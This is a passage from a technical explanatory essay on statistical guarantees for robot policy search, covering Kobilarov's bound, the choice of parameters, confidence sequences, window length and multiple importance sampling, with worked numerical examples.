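The plain reweighted average plus the same margin is also a valid upper bound, because the plain average is never below the robust estimate. When costs are zero or more, an extreme weight can only raise the plain average, and an upper bound that is too high is still correct. The bound is therefore valid without Catoni's function, which keeps a few extreme weights from making it uselessly high. A lower bound on the cost would need the function, because an extreme weight could otherwise push the bound above the true value.

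### The margin for a well-chosen α

The divergence term rises in proportion to α, and the sampling term falls in proportion to 1/α. Their sum is smallest when they are equal, at

α = √(2·log(1/δ)/(nV)).

Each term is then √(V·log(1/δ)/(2n)), and the margin is

√(2V·log(1/δ)/(LM)).

For collisions, b = 1, so V is the average of e^D2 over the window. Take 2,000 runs, as with Kobilarov's batches of 200 and window of 10, and suppose that the new policy is identical to the earlier ones, so that e^D2 = 1. With 95% confidence, log(1/0.05) is about 3.00 and the margin is

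√(2 × 3.00 / 2,000) ≈ 0.055,

or 5.5 percentage points. The best α is also 0.055, and each of the two terms contributes about 2.7 points. If 60 of the 2,000 runs ended in a collision, the estimate is 3.0% and the upper bound 8.5%.

The margin depends on the square root of e^D2. If e^D2 averages 2.72 over the window, as in the earlier example where all three gains change, the margin for 2,000 runs rises from 5.5 to 9.0 points. For a single batch of 200 runs, the margin is 29 points. Keeping the spread at 0.5 instead of shrinking it to 0.4 makes the likelihood ratio unbounded but raises this margin only to 30 points.

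The advantage over Cantelli's inequality grows with the confidence level. At 99.9%, still with 200 runs, Cantelli's margin is 3.7 and Kobilarov's is 0.43.

The bound tolerates moderate errors in α. If α is twice or half its best value, the margin grows by 25%, from 5.5 to 6.8 points, but if α is ten times too large or too small, the margin is five times as wide.

When the runs come directly from the new policy, Kobilarov's bound is wider than it needs to be. For costs between 0 and 1, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality that Alquier derives gives a margin of √(log(1/δ)/(2n)), which is 2.7 points here, exactly half of Kobilarov's 5.5. Kobilarov's margin is larger because it measures spread around zero instead of around the mean. The mean square of such a cost can be as high as 1, while its variance is at most 1/4, and the margin depends on the square root of the quantity used.

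### Newer ways to average heavy-tailed data

*Mean estimation and regression under heavy-tailed distributions* (2019) describes two drawbacks of Catoni's estimator. The right α depends on the variance, which is usually unknown, and on the confidence level. According to *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026), an estimator that Lee and Valiant published in 2022 comes arbitrarily close to Catoni's accuracy in large samples without using the variance. The dependence on the confidence level is unavoidable, because without further information about the data, no single estimator is optimal over a wide range of confidence levels.

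The unknown variance is less of a problem for policy search because Kobilarov has a known limit on it, b²·e^D2, which follows from the formulas of the policy distributions. The limit is useful because an estimator that works without the variance still doesn't tell the user how wide the margin is. Catoni points out that computing a confidence interval requires more information, most simply a known limit on the variance.

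*Logarithmic Smoothing for Pessimistic Off-Policy Evaluation, Selection and Learning* (Sakhi, Aouali and colleagues, 2024) bounds the cost without using the second moment. It studies systems such as online advertising, where each cost is the negative of a reward and lies between −1 and 0. Like Kobilarov's method, it damps large weights with a logarithm. Because the costs are negative, damping raises the estimated cost, so the estimate errs on the cautious side. In Kobilarov's method, damping a collision lowers the estimate, and the divergence term has to compensate.

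Their method can be applied to collisions by scoring the collision-free runs instead. Let Xⱼ be the likelihood ratio if run j stayed clear and 0 if it collided, so that the mean of Xⱼ is the new policy's probability of a collision-free run. For a preset λ > 0, the bound of Sakhi and colleagues then says that, with probability 1 − δ, this probability is at least

(1/λ) · (exp[(1/n)·Σⱼ log(1 + λXⱼ) − log(1/δ)/n] − 1).

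The proof needs only Markov's inequality and the mean of 1 + λXⱼ, so it applies to gains as well as to advertisements. With 60 collisions in 2,000 direct runs and λ = 0.055, the upper bound on the collision probability is 5.9%, compared with 8.5% for Kobilarov's bound. The relative advantage shrinks as the policies become more different, because the bound then depends on the ratios of all the collision-free runs, which vary.

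### The minimum over α

The proof covers a single value of α fixed before seeing the data, but Proposition 1 takes the minimum over all positive values. For each α, the bound fails with probability at most δ, but different values can fail on different samples. The minimum fails whenever the bound fails for any α, so it can fail with probability greater than δ.

*Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) notes that the best value of the free parameter in a related bound depends on the data, and that the bound does not hold for all values at once. Catoni's basic inequality also takes α as given. When he later calculates α from the sample, he calls this "a new difficulty" and adds a further term to the bound.

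How much minimising over α weakens the guarantee depends on what information the search uses. The margin depends only on V, n and δ, not on the observed costs, so an engineer who knows V in advance can use the formula for the best α without weakening the guarantee. With a window of several iterations, V is not strictly known in advance, because it depends on policies that the optimiser chose from earlier runs. A guess of V is good enough, since an error of a factor of two widens the margin by only 6%.

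The α that minimises the whole expression depends on which runs collided, because the expression includes Ĵ(α). Ĵ(α) falls as α rises, so the minimising α is never below the formula's value. The more that stronger damping lowers the estimate, the further the minimising α lies above that value.

The draft submitted for review gave a closed-form value of α. A reviewer asked how much this choice affected the tightness of the bound, since it did not appear to be the best one. Kobilarov agreed that the choice was important, replied that the optimal value was "typically close" to the closed-form one, and offered to add a graph comparing the two. The published paper has no such graph, and its proposition contains the minimum instead of the closed-form value. Neither he nor the reviewer discussed whether a search is valid.

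His reply is plausible for moderate weights. With 60 collisions in 2,000 direct runs, the preset α gives a valid bound of 8.5%, and searching over α would lower it by less than 0.00001 percentage points.

A valid search over several values widens the margin. The standard method is to choose a list of k values beforehand and allow each value's bound a failure probability of δ/k. The probability that any of the k bounds fails is then at most δ, so the user may pick the lowest. This changes log(1/δ) in the formula to log(k/δ). For 2,000 runs with e^D2 = 1, a list of 10 values raises the margin from 5.5 to 7.3 points, and a list of 100 raises it to 8.7.

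The list can be short. Ten values, each double the last, span a 512-fold range, and if the best α lies in that range, one of them is within a factor of 1.41 of it. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022) describes how to extend such a list to every value in an interval, and notes that the same technique can tune the cut-off for large likelihood ratios. *More PAC-Bayes bounds* (2023) instead divides the possible outcomes into groups and fixes one parameter value for each, which still adds a term to the bound that is logarithmic in the number of groups.

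A hypothetical example shows whether a search is worthwhile. Suppose e^D2 is 2.72 and ordinary collisions contribute 3 percentage points to the estimate. One more collision has a likelihood ratio of 100, which adds 5 percentage points to the plain average of the 2,000 runs.

- The plain average with the best preset α gives a bound of 17.0%.
- The robust estimate with the same α gives 15.5%.
- An unrestricted search over α gives 15.4%, without a valid guarantee.
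- A search over ten values that pays for the choice gives 18.0% at best.

The damping saves 1.5 points, while an honest search costs far more than it gains. A preset α is the better choice here.

The methods that build on Kobilarov's bound minimise it over the policy and α together. Sheckells and colleagues do this in PROPS, the policy search method they used for their car, and still state that the result holds with probability 1 − δ. PAC-NMPC does the same, and Polevoy and colleagues kept this minimisation in their 2026 version for the aircraft.

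PAC-NMPC also uses a single α for two bounds, one on the expected cost and one on the collision probability. Polevoy and colleagues minimise the cost bound plus γ times the collision bound, with γ = 10. The α that minimises this sum generally doesn't give the tightest collision bound. If the cost ceiling is 10 and e^D2 = 1, the shared α is about a third of the best value for the collision bound. The collision margin is then 1.74 times as wide as necessary, which for 2,000 runs means 9.5 percentage points instead of 5.5. After the search, the user could recalculate the collision bound with its own preset α, without any more runs.

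### The ceiling b and runs that nobody has seen

The constant b enters the proof through the mean square of ℓᵢⱼ, which is an expectation over every run the old policy could produce. So b must be at least as large as the cost of any possible run, including runs outside the sample. Kobilarov defines the cost accordingly, with 0 ≤ J(τ) ≤ b "for any τ". A collision cost meets this condition with b = 1, because it never exceeds 1.

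For other costs, the PAC-NMPC paper by Polevoy and colleagues has a weaker condition, requiring only that b is at least as large as the costs of the sampled runs. The largest observed cost would already satisfy this. The following example shows how that can go wrong.

Suppose a run has a cost of 1 with probability 99.9% and 1,000 with probability 0.1%, so the expected cost is about 2.0. A batch of 200 direct runs has an 82% chance of containing no run with a cost of 1,000. The largest observed cost is then 1, and using b = 1 gives a margin of 0.17 and an upper bound of about 1.17. A bound with a stated confidence of 95% would therefore fall below the expected cost in 82% of batches.

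With the correct ceiling, b = 1,000, the bound is valid but too loose to be useful. The margin is proportional to b, so it rises to 173, while the expected cost is only 2. Reducing the margin to 1 would take about six million runs.

In PAC-NMPC's first simulation, the cost is a quadratic penalty on the car's final state. The simulated dynamics include Gaussian noise, which can in principle carry the car any distance from its goal, so the cost has no finite upper limit. In the 2026 version, Polevoy and colleagues define the cost as positive and without an upper limit, and again state b over the sampled runs. They also add a bound on a learned estimate of the cost still to come after the planned manoeuvre. The planner accepts a plan only if this bound is below the estimate for the aircraft's current position. The missing upper limit therefore affects which plans the planner may choose, but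 it affects the bound on the collision probability only through the shared α.

An engineer can restore the condition by capping the cost, for example by recording every cost above 20 as 20. The bound with b = 20 is then valid for the capped cost, but the true expected cost may be higher. The engineer can estimate how much higher only if some of the runs had costs above 20. A natural limit is better where the task has one. For example, if the cost is the time taken in seconds and the operator stops every run after 60 seconds, the cost cannot exceed 60.

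## What a 95% confidence level promises

Suppose Kobilarov's bound shows, with 95% confidence, that a new policy's collision probability is at most 10%. A probability of at most 10% means that about 100 or fewer of 1,000 future runs of the new policy should end in a collision. The 95% accounts for chance in the runs already collected. Another set of runs from the same earlier policies would have had different gusts and gains, so it would have given a different bound. If an engineer repeated the data collection many times, at least 95% of the resulting bounds would be correct.

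At 95% confidence, an unsafe policy passes the test at most 5% of the time, but a much larger share of the accepted policies can be unsafe. Suppose an engineer tests 100 unrelated policies, 90 of which collide in more than 10% of runs, and accepts a policy if its bound is at most 10%. On average, up to 4.5 of the 90 unsafe policies can pass. If five of the ten safe ones also pass, nearly half of the accepted policies are unsafe. The average of 4.5 is the worst case, because a policy that collides in far more than 10% of runs will almost never pass.

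In the introduction to his paper, Kobilarov conflates the confidence level with the collision probability when he gives "with 99% chance the robot will not collide with obstacles" as an example of a guarantee. Read literally, the example describes a single run and requires a collision probability of at most 1%. His bound gives a weaker guarantee. After 2,000 direct runs without a collision, it is still 6.8% at 99% confidence, so the policy might collide in 68 of 1,000 runs. Elsewhere in the introduction, he distinguishes the two.

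In their 2026 paper on PAC-NMPC, Polevoy and colleagues write the guarantee as a probability of a probability:

P( P(the robot stays safe for the whole plan, given its current state) ≥ 1 − β ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The inner probability is over the future run, and the outer one is over the draw of the samples. For their aircraft, they set δ to 0.05 and allow a violation probability of at most 0.1, which gives almost the same statement as at the start of this section. But each plan covers only 1.1 seconds, and a violation includes coming within 0.6 metres of an observed obstacle or leaving the permitted range of speeds or heights. If δ were 0, only the inner probability would remain, but log(1/δ) would be infinite, so no finite number of samples would be enough.

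### What more confidence costs

The margin is proportional to √log(1/δ), so raising the confidence level widens it fairly little. The table assumes the new policy is identical to the earlier ones, so e^D2 = 1. The last column gives the number of runs needed to keep the margin at 5.5 percentage points.

| Confidence | log(1/δ) | Margin with 2,000 runs | Runs for a margin of 5.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
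| 95% | 3.00 | 5.5 points | 2,000 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 6.8 points | about 3,070 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 8.3 points | about 4,610 |
| 99.9999% | 13.82 | 11.8 points | about 9,220 |

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% widens the margin by 24%, and raising it to 99.9% widens it by 52%. Halving the margin at a fixed confidence level takes four times as many runs, or 8,000 instead of 2,000. With about that many runs, an engineer could instead keep the margin at 5.5 points and reduce the chance of a wrong bound from one in twenty to about one in 160,000, so there is little reason to accept 95% when a wrong bound could lead to a crash. But a higher confidence level protects only against unlucky samples and does not help if the robot has changed since the runs.

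### Checking the bound at every iteration

Kobilarov's loop checks a new bound at every iteration until one falls below the threshold. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being wrong, so the chance that at least one is wrong grows with the number of iterations. His plots for the point robot run to about iteration 28. If 28 bounds were independent and each had a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 1 − 0.95^28, or 76%. The real figure is probably lower, because successive windows share most of their runs and the bounds are conservative.

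A wrong bound does harm only if the search stops because of it, but the stopping rule makes that more likely. Suppose every policy in the search has a true collision probability of 12% and the threshold is 10%. The search should never stop, yet it has 28 chances to draw a sample that looks good enough to stop it.

Kobilarov writes that one can stop the optimisation "at any time" and predict how the newest policy will perform. This is correct if the stopping time does not depend on the results, for example if the optimisation always ends after 28 iterations. If someone uses the bound to decide when to stop, the 95% confidence level no longer applies.

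The simplest correction is to divide δ equally among the checks, as for a list of α values. This correction, called the union bound, works however strongly the checks depend on each other, even if each check concerns a different policy. With 28 checks, log(1/0.05) = 3.00 becomes log(28/0.05) = 6.33, so the margin grows by a factor of √(6.33/3.00) = 1.45. For 2,000 runs, it rises from 5.5 to 8.0 points. Checking only every fourth iteration leaves seven checks and widens the margin by 28% instead of 45%.

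The engineer must choose the maximum number of checks in advance. If the search fails all 28, no allowance for errors is left for further checks. *A Sensitivity Approach to Causal Inference Under Limited Overlap* (2025) makes the same objection to union bounds with a preset end date when an analyst may keep collecting data for as long as they like.

One solution is to give later checks ever smaller shares of δ. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026), a paper on testing explanations of how neural networks work, gives check n the share

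δₙ = 6δ/(π²n²).

These shares add up to δ even over infinitely many checks, because the sum of 1/n² is π²/6. With δ = 0.05, the margin is 8% wider at the first iteration than it would be for a single check, 84% wider at the 28th and about twice as wide at the 100th. Compared with dividing δ equally among 28 checks, this gives a narrower margin up to the fourth check and a wider one from the fifth on. For a search that usually needs 15 or 20 iterations, it is therefore better to fix a maximum number of iterations and divide δ equally among them.

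The correction matters more for a planner. Polevoy and colleagues' aircraft replans every 0.1 seconds from 1,024 sampled trajectories, each time with δ = 0.05. In a one-minute flight it calculates 600 bounds on the violation probability, and on average up to 30 of them may be wrong. Each bound has a margin of at least 7.6 percentage points, which leaves some room below the 10% limit. A 95% guarantee that all 600 bounds are correct would raise the margin to at least 13.5 points, so no plan could pass, even if none of its samples violated a constraint. Polevoy and colleagues state that each bound applies only to its own short plan and does not guarantee safety over the whole flight.

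### Confidence sequences

The union bound is wasteful if the checks all concern the same policy, because two estimates based on nearly the same runs tend to be wrong together. A confidence sequence makes use of this. It is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ. Waudby-Smith, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits*, explain the difference from ordinary confidence intervals by the position of "for all n":

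Ordinary intervals: for all n, P(interval n is correct) ≥ 1 − δ.

Confidence sequence: P(for all n, interval n is correct) ≥ 1 − δ.

The second guarantee is equivalent to the interval being correct with probability at least 1 − δ at every stopping time, meaning under every rule that decides when to stop from the data so far. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) gives a short proof. If the interval is wrong when a rule stops, then the series contains a wrong interval, which happens with probability at most δ under the second guarantee. Conversely, suppose every rule ends on a wrong interval with probability at most δ. This includes the rule that stops at the first wrong interval, which ends on a wrong interval whenever the series contains one, so the series contains a wrong interval with probability at most δ.

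Howard, Ramdas and colleagues (2018), in *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences*, trace confidence sequences to Darling and Robbins in 1967. They simulated 100,000 tosses of a fair coin 10,000 times. With ordinary 95% intervals, the chance of having seen at least one wrong interval kept growing as tosses accumulated. Their confidence sequences kept that chance within 5%, and one version was less than twice as wide as an ordinary interval over five orders of magnitude in sample size. For 2,000 direct runs scored 0 or 1, their simplest formula gives a two-sided margin of 4.6 percentage points, compared with 3.0 for Hoeffding's inequality at a fixed sample size.

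Kobilarov's proof already contains most of what a confidence sequence needs. Fix the new policy ν and the value of α, and after n runs let

Wₙ = exp( αn·J(ν) − Σⱼ ψ(α·ℓⱼ) − (α²/2)·Σⱼ Vⱼ ),

where ℓⱼ is again the reweighted cost of run j and Vⱼ is b²·e^D2 for the policy that produced the run. W starts at 1, and the inequalities in his proof show that each run multiplies it by a factor with an expected value of at most 1. Markov's inequality then says that W is at least 1/δ after a preset number of runs with probability at most δ. Ville's inequality, from 1939, gives the same limit for the probability that W ever reaches 1/δ. Rearranging W < 1/δ yields Kobilarov's bound, with the same margin, for all sample sizes at once.

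For a single fixed policy, the engineer can check the bound after every run without widening it, provided that α stays fixed and all old runs stay in the sum. But a fixed α gives the smallest margin at only one sample size. If α is chosen for 2,000 runs, the margin is 30 percentage points after 200 runs and 3.0 after 20,000. Choosing α for each of those sizes would reduce the margins to 17 and 1.7 points.

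Wang and Ramdas (2022), in *Catoni-style confidence sequences for heavy-tailed mean estimation*, avoid this by letting α shrink as data arrive, with each value depending only on earlier data. They require a constant mean and a known upper limit on the variance. When they checked intervals repeatedly in simulations with heavy-tailed data, Catoni's ordinary interval exceeded its 5% error level early on, while their sequence did not. A sequence they built from ordinary Catoni intervals by dividing δ over all sample sizes needed 880 samples to show that a mean was above zero, compared with 246 for their own method.

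### Off-policy versions and their assumptions

Waudby-Smith and colleagues construct confidence sequences for a policy that has not been run, from data that other policies collected. Their setting is the contextual bandit, in which a program sees some information, chooses an action at random and receives a reward. A robot run fits this description if the randomly drawn gains are the action and the reward is 1 for a collision-free run and 0 otherwise.

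Their method works like a series of bets. For each candidate value q of the probability of a collision-free run, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets that the true probability is higher. If q is the true value, the bets are fair, and by Ville's inequality the gambler's money ever reaches 20 with probability at most 5%. The method rules out every q against which the money has reached 20. After run i, the money is multiplied by

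1 + λᵢ·(Xᵢ − q),

where Xᵢ is again the likelihood ratio for a collision-free run and 0 for a collision. The size of the bet, λᵢ, may depend on earlier runs but not on run i itself.

With 60 collisions in 2,000 direct runs, the betting method's upper bound on the collision probability is 4.0% if the engineer guessed a collision rate of 3% in advance and chose the bets accordingly, and 5.3% if the guess was 5%. Kobilarov's bound is 8.5% for the same data. The betting bound is tighter here even though it allows the engineer to stop at any time, because it adapts to how little the outcomes vary. Its advantage shrinks when the likelihood ratios vary a lot.

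The assumptions resemble Kobilarov's. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the probabilities with which the earlier policies chose their actions are known. Those policies may have learned from previous data. Each likelihood ratio must be finite, but the ratios need no common upper limit. According to *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026), some other methods need such a limit or produce wider intervals when the ratios are large. Earlier actions must not affect later outcomes, so the assumption fails if a crash bends the robot's axle. If the policy's performance drifts for other reasons, a second version of the method covers its average performance so far. A robot that collided in 2% of its first 1,000 runs and 10% of the next 1,000 would have an average of 6%, which would be a poor estimate of its collision probability on the next run.

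For policy search, the more important restriction is that the policy under evaluation must stay the same. This suits an operator who keeps running the old policy and switches to a chosen candidate once its bound is low enough, but Kobilarov's loop produces a new candidate at every iteration. In *Anytime-valid Optimal Policy Identification*, Molitor (2026) gives each of m candidates a confidence sequence with error δ/m, so that all are valid together at all times. The penalty for adding candidates grows only with log m, but the analyst must list them before collecting data, and Kobilarov's optimiser creates them from the data. The loop therefore still needs a union bound over iterations and a way to correct for using the same runs to choose and evaluate a policy.

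In simpler problems, an optimisation can stop with a valid guarantee. *Stopping Rules for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Anytime-Valid Confidence Sequences* (2025) gives a rule for stopping a standard optimisation method once a confidence sequence shows that its result is close enough to the best possible. Its main analysis is for convex problems, in which every local minimum is also global. Kobilarov's costs need not have this property.

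Researchers who evaluate robots with fresh runs have also begun to account for how they decide when to stop testing. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025), the evaluator sets the error level and a maximum number of trials beforehand, then decides after each pair of trials whether to continue. *AnyRank* (2026) extends sequential testing to ranking several policies. According to the paper, robotics papers typically rely on large-sample approximations, although hardware budgets often allow too few trials to justify them.

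### Separate bounds on cost and collisions

Kobilarov calculates separate bounds for the expected cost and the collision probability. If each has 95% confidence, the probability that both are correct is only guaranteed to be at least 90%. In his introduction, he nevertheless states both bounds in one sentence with a single confidence level of 99%.

In *Robust Perception-Based Navigation using PAC-NMPC with a Learned Value Function*, Polevoy, Gonzales and colleagues (2025) give two separate inequalities, each holding with probability 1 − δ. When they explain δ = 0.05, "with 95% confidence" seems to cover both limits together, but the inequalities guarantee 95% confidence only for each limit separately. The 2026 version adds a bound on the cost still to come, which lowers the guaranteed joint confidence from 90% to 85%.

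A joint 95% statement about cost and collisions can give each bound an error probability of δ/2, or 2.5%, which widens both margins by 11%. An engineer who cares mostly about collisions can instead give the collision bound 4% and the cost bound 1%, which widens the collision margin by less than 4% and the cost margin by 24%. If both bounds have to hold at all 28 checks, dividing the error probability equally among the 56 statements makes every margin 53% wider than it would be for a single statement. With 2,000 runs, the collision margin is then 8.4 percentage points instead of 5.5.

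## How many past iterations to include

Including more past iterations tightens Kobilarov's bound only up to a point. The extra runs narrow the margin, but older policies differ more from the new one, which widens it. Kobilarov pools several iterations because he finds it useful for getting sharp bounds, and he suggests that reusing more old samples could tighten his flight results further.

### When one more batch helps

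Kobilarov gives no rule for choosing L, but one follows from his margin. For collisions, the margin with the best preset α is √(2V·log(1/δ)/(LM)), where V is the average of e^D2 over the window. Let S be the sum of the L values of e^D2, so that V = S/L. The square of the margin is then proportional to

S / L².

If an engineer adds one more batch whose e^D2 is x, this becomes (S + x)/(L + 1)². The new value is smaller than the old one if

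x < S · [(L + 1)²/L² − 1] = (S/L) · (2 + 1/L).

An extra batch therefore helps only if its e^D2 is below (2 + 1/L) times the current average, where L is the number of batches already included. The second batch's e^D2 must be less than three times that of the first, and the eleventh's less than 2.1 times the average of the first ten. The rule doesn't depend on M or δ, so the window is the same for batches of 50 or 1,000 runs and at any confidence level.

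A batch's age is only a proxy for how far its policy is from the new one. If the search leaves a region and later returns, a batch from eight iterations ago may be closer to the new policy than one from three iterations ago, and the engineer should keep the closer one. A single batch with an infinite e^D2 also makes the equally weighted average over the whole window infinite.

The rule uses only the formulas of the policy distributions, not the observed costs. Calculating the bound for several windows and reporting the lowest, by contrast, needs the same correction as a search over α.

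### Three gains and a shrinking spread

The figures below are calculated for a hypothetical search over three independent gains. The means stay fixed, every spread shrinks by 10% per iteration, each batch has 200 runs, and the confidence level is 95%. The Gaussian formula gives e^D2 for each old batch.

| Batches in the window | e^D2 of the oldest batch | Average e^D2 | Margin, percentage points |
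|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.06 | 1.06 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.13 | 13.0 |
| 3 | 1.45 | 1.24 | 11.1 |
| 5 | 2.29 | 1.56 | 9.7 |
| 7 | 3.88 | 2.09 | 9.5 |
| 8 | 5.13 | 2.47 | 9.6 |
| 10 | 9.16 | 3.58 | 10.4 |

The best window has seven batches. The eighth has an e^D2 of 5.13, which is above the rule's limit of 2.09 × (2 + 1/7) = 4.48. Five batches are almost as good as seven. Including a few too many does little harm, since ten batches give a margin of 10.4 points, still far better than the 17.8 points from one batch.

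With 100 parameters and the same 10% shrinkage, e^D2 is about 6.3 for the latest batch and 541 for the one before it. The rule allows at most 18.9, so only the latest batch is useful. It gives a margin of 43 points, and adding the earlier batch raises the margin to 202 points, which is meaningless for a probability. Older runs would be useful if the updates were slower. If the spreads shrank by 1% per iteration, the best window would be eight batches, with a margin of 8.0 points.

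A search can also move its means while the spreads stay the same. Suppose the means drift steadily in one direction by c standard deviations per iteration, measured as the straight-line distance across all the gains. Then e^D2 is exp(c²k²) for a batch from k iterations back, and the best window is about 1/c batches. That is two batches for c = 0.5, five for c = 0.2, and ten for c = 0.1. The window should therefore reach back to the policy whose mean is about one standard deviation from the new one.

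### Windows in practice

The published windows range from one to twenty batches. The last column shows the margin on a collision probability at 95% confidence, assuming every policy in the window is identical to the new one. When the policies differ, as real ones do, Kobilarov's formula gives a wider margin.

| Work | Robot | L | M | Runs | Smallest margin, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kobilarov | Point robot | up to 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 5.5 |
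| Kobilarov | Simulated quadrotor | 5 | 200 | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| Sheckells and colleagues | One-fifth-scale car, trained in simulation | 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 7.7 |
| Polevoy and colleagues, 2022 | Simulated car | 5 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 3.4 |
| Polevoy and colleagues, 2022 | One-tenth-scale car | 2 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 5.4 |
| Polevoy and colleagues, 2022 | Aircraft | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 7.6 |
| Polevoy and colleagues, 2026 | Simulated car | 5 | 1,024 | 5,120 | 3.4 |
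| Polevoy and colleagues, 2026 | Aircraft | 1 | 1,024 | 1,024 | 7.6 |

Neither Kobilarov nor Sheckells and colleagues explain their choice of window. Sheckells and colleagues trained for 260 iterations with small batches. Under the drift rule, a window of 20 equally weighted batches is best if the means move by about 0.05 standard deviations per iteration, which is slow but plausible for much of a search that long.

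For the aircraft in the 2022 paper, Polevoy and colleagues give computing time as the reason. Their planner has 0.2 seconds to make each new plan, and in that time it runs about 22 rounds of sampling and optimisation. Each time the optimiser evaluates a candidate distribution, it has to recalculate the likelihood ratio of every run in the window, which is 5,120 ratios with L = 5 and 1,024 with L = 1.

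The short window may have done little harm. An aircraft plan has 12 time steps with four inputs each, or 48 parameters. If each round shrank every parameter's spread by 10%, e^D2 would be 2.4 for the latest batch and 20.5 for the one before, which is well above the limit of 7.3. Adding the earlier batch would then widen the margin from 11.9 to 18.3 points.

This comparison treats the new policy as given, whereas PROPS and PAC-NMPC choose it by minimising the bound. The divergence term grows with the new policy's distance from every policy in the window, so a long window keeps the new policy close to old ones. The search therefore takes smaller steps, and the old runs stay more useful than they would under an update rule that does not account for them, such as reward-weighted regression.

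### Giving old batches less weight

A window with equal weights either includes a batch fully or leaves it out. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) shows how wasteful this can be. It studies how websites can use logs from several old policies for choosing content to estimate the value of a new one. In its example, there are two kinds of visitor and two possible pages. The right page is worth 10 and the wrong one 1. The new policy shows the right page 80% of the time, while one old policy did so 90% of the time and the other only 20%.

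With one logged visit from each old policy, the equally weighted estimate has a variance of 64.27. Nearly all of that variance comes from the dissimilar policy's large likelihood ratios, so if the website discards that policy's visit, the variance falls by a factor of fifteen, to 4.27, even though half the data is gone. Weighting each visit in inverse proportion to its variance lowers the variance slightly further, to 4.20, and gives the dissimilar policy a weight of just 1.7%.

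The same idea works in Kobilarov's bound. Give each batch i a weight aᵢ, with all weights adding up to 1, and its own damping parameter αᵢ in proportion to that weight. The robust estimate becomes

Σᵢ Σⱼ ψ(αᵢ·ℓᵢⱼ) / (M · Σᵢ αᵢ),

and the steps of the proof carry over unchanged. (As before, this treats the new policy as fixed before the runs.) With the best overall scale for the αᵢ, the margin for collisions is

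√(2·log(1/δ) · Σᵢ aᵢ²·e^D2ᵢ / M),

where D2ᵢ is the divergence of the new policy from policy i. Equal weights of 1/L give the earlier formula. The sum is smallest when each weight is proportional to 1/e^D2ᵢ, and the margin is then

√(2·log(1/δ) / Σᵢ (M/e^D2ᵢ)).

Each term M/e^D2ᵢ is the effective sample size of one batch. These sizes add up, so including an old batch can no longer harm the estimate. At worst, its e^D2 is infinite and it gets a weight of zero.

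In the example with three gains, ten batches weighted in this way are equivalent to about 900 direct runs, and the margin is 8.2 points instead of 10.4. The latest batch has a weight of 21% and the oldest 2.4%. Extending the window without limit would reduce the margin only to 7.9 points, because older batches add almost nothing. With 100 parameters, the weights keep the second batch from making the estimate worse, but including it reduces the margin only to 43.1 points, from 43.4 for the latest batch alone.

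### Dividing by the mixture of earlier policies

So far, the denominator of each likelihood ratio has been the density under the one policy that produced the run. Any other policy in the window could have produced the same gains, and using this fact improves the estimate. The balance heuristic, which Veach and Guibas introduced in computer graphics in 1995, divides by the average density of all the policies in the window:

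w(ξ) = π(ξ|ν) / [(1/L) · Σᵢ π(ξ|νᵢ)].

The denominator is the density of a mixture in which each run comes from a randomly chosen earlier policy. Combining samples from several distributions in this way is called multiple importance sampling.

The mixture density is always at least 1/L times the density of any single policy in it. So if the new policy is identical to one of the L earlier ones, the mixture ratio cannot exceed L, however far away the others are. If the new policy is only close to one of them, and the ratio to that policy is at most 1.4, the mixture ratio is at most 1.4·L. In the example with three gains and ten batches, the ordinary ratio reaches 23.6 for runs from the oldest policy, while the mixture ratio never exceeds 3.9.

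Agarwal and colleagues prove that the balance heuristic never has a higher variance than equal weights with ordinary ratios. In their website example, it reduces the variance from 64.27 to 12.43. Discarding the dissimilar policy's data reduces it further, to 4.27, so the balance heuristic does not always make the best use of the data.

The mixture ratio compares more favourably under Kobilarov's bound, because his margin depends on the mean square instead of the variance. The mean square of the mixture ratio is at most L divided by the sum of the 1/e^D2ᵢ, so the margin is never wider than with the best fixed weights. In the three-gain example, it is 8.0 points instead of 8.2. The mean square no longer has an exact formula, because the denominator is a sum of Gaussians, but an engineer can calculate it numerically or use this upper limit.

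Papini, Metelli and colleagues brought multiple importance sampling into policy search with *Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2019). *Conservative Optimistic Policy Optimization via Multiple Importance Sampling* (2021) builds on that work.

### Weights that depend on later policies

Montenegro and colleagues (2025) show that the balance heuristic can be biased in a sequential search, even when the policy under evaluation is fixed in advance. This cross-time bias, as they call it, arises because the weight of an early run depends on the densities of later policies, which the optimiser chose using that same run.

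An invented example shows how it arises. Controller A always collides and controller B never does. The first policy picks each controller with probability 0.5 and makes one run. If that run collides, the optimiser lowers the probability of A to 0.1 for the second policy; otherwise it leaves the probability at 0.5. The second policy also makes one run. The goal is to estimate the collision probability of a policy that picks each controller with probability 0.5, which is 0.50.

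Ordinary ratios with equal weights give 0.50 on average. The balance heuristic gives 0.58, because lowering the probability of A after a collision also lowers the mixture density of A, which increases the weight of the earlier collision. This estimate is too high, which is the safer error. But if the optimiser raised the probability of A to 0.9 after a collision, perhaps because A is faster, the average would be 0.46, which is too low. In a batch of 200 runs, each run has less influence on the next policy, so the bias should be smaller. Montenegro and colleagues still consider the bias hard to quantify or control, and they design their method to avoid it.

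The balance heuristic also requires more computation and memory, because the computer has to store every policy in the window and evaluate each new run under the old policies and each old run under the new one. This is trivial for the point robot, which has nine numbers per policy, but storing large neural networks can take a lot of memory.

### Reusing runs to learn faster

Montenegro and colleagues return to the ordinary ratio w, which involves only the policy that produced the run, and replace it with

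1 / ((1 − λ)/w + λ),

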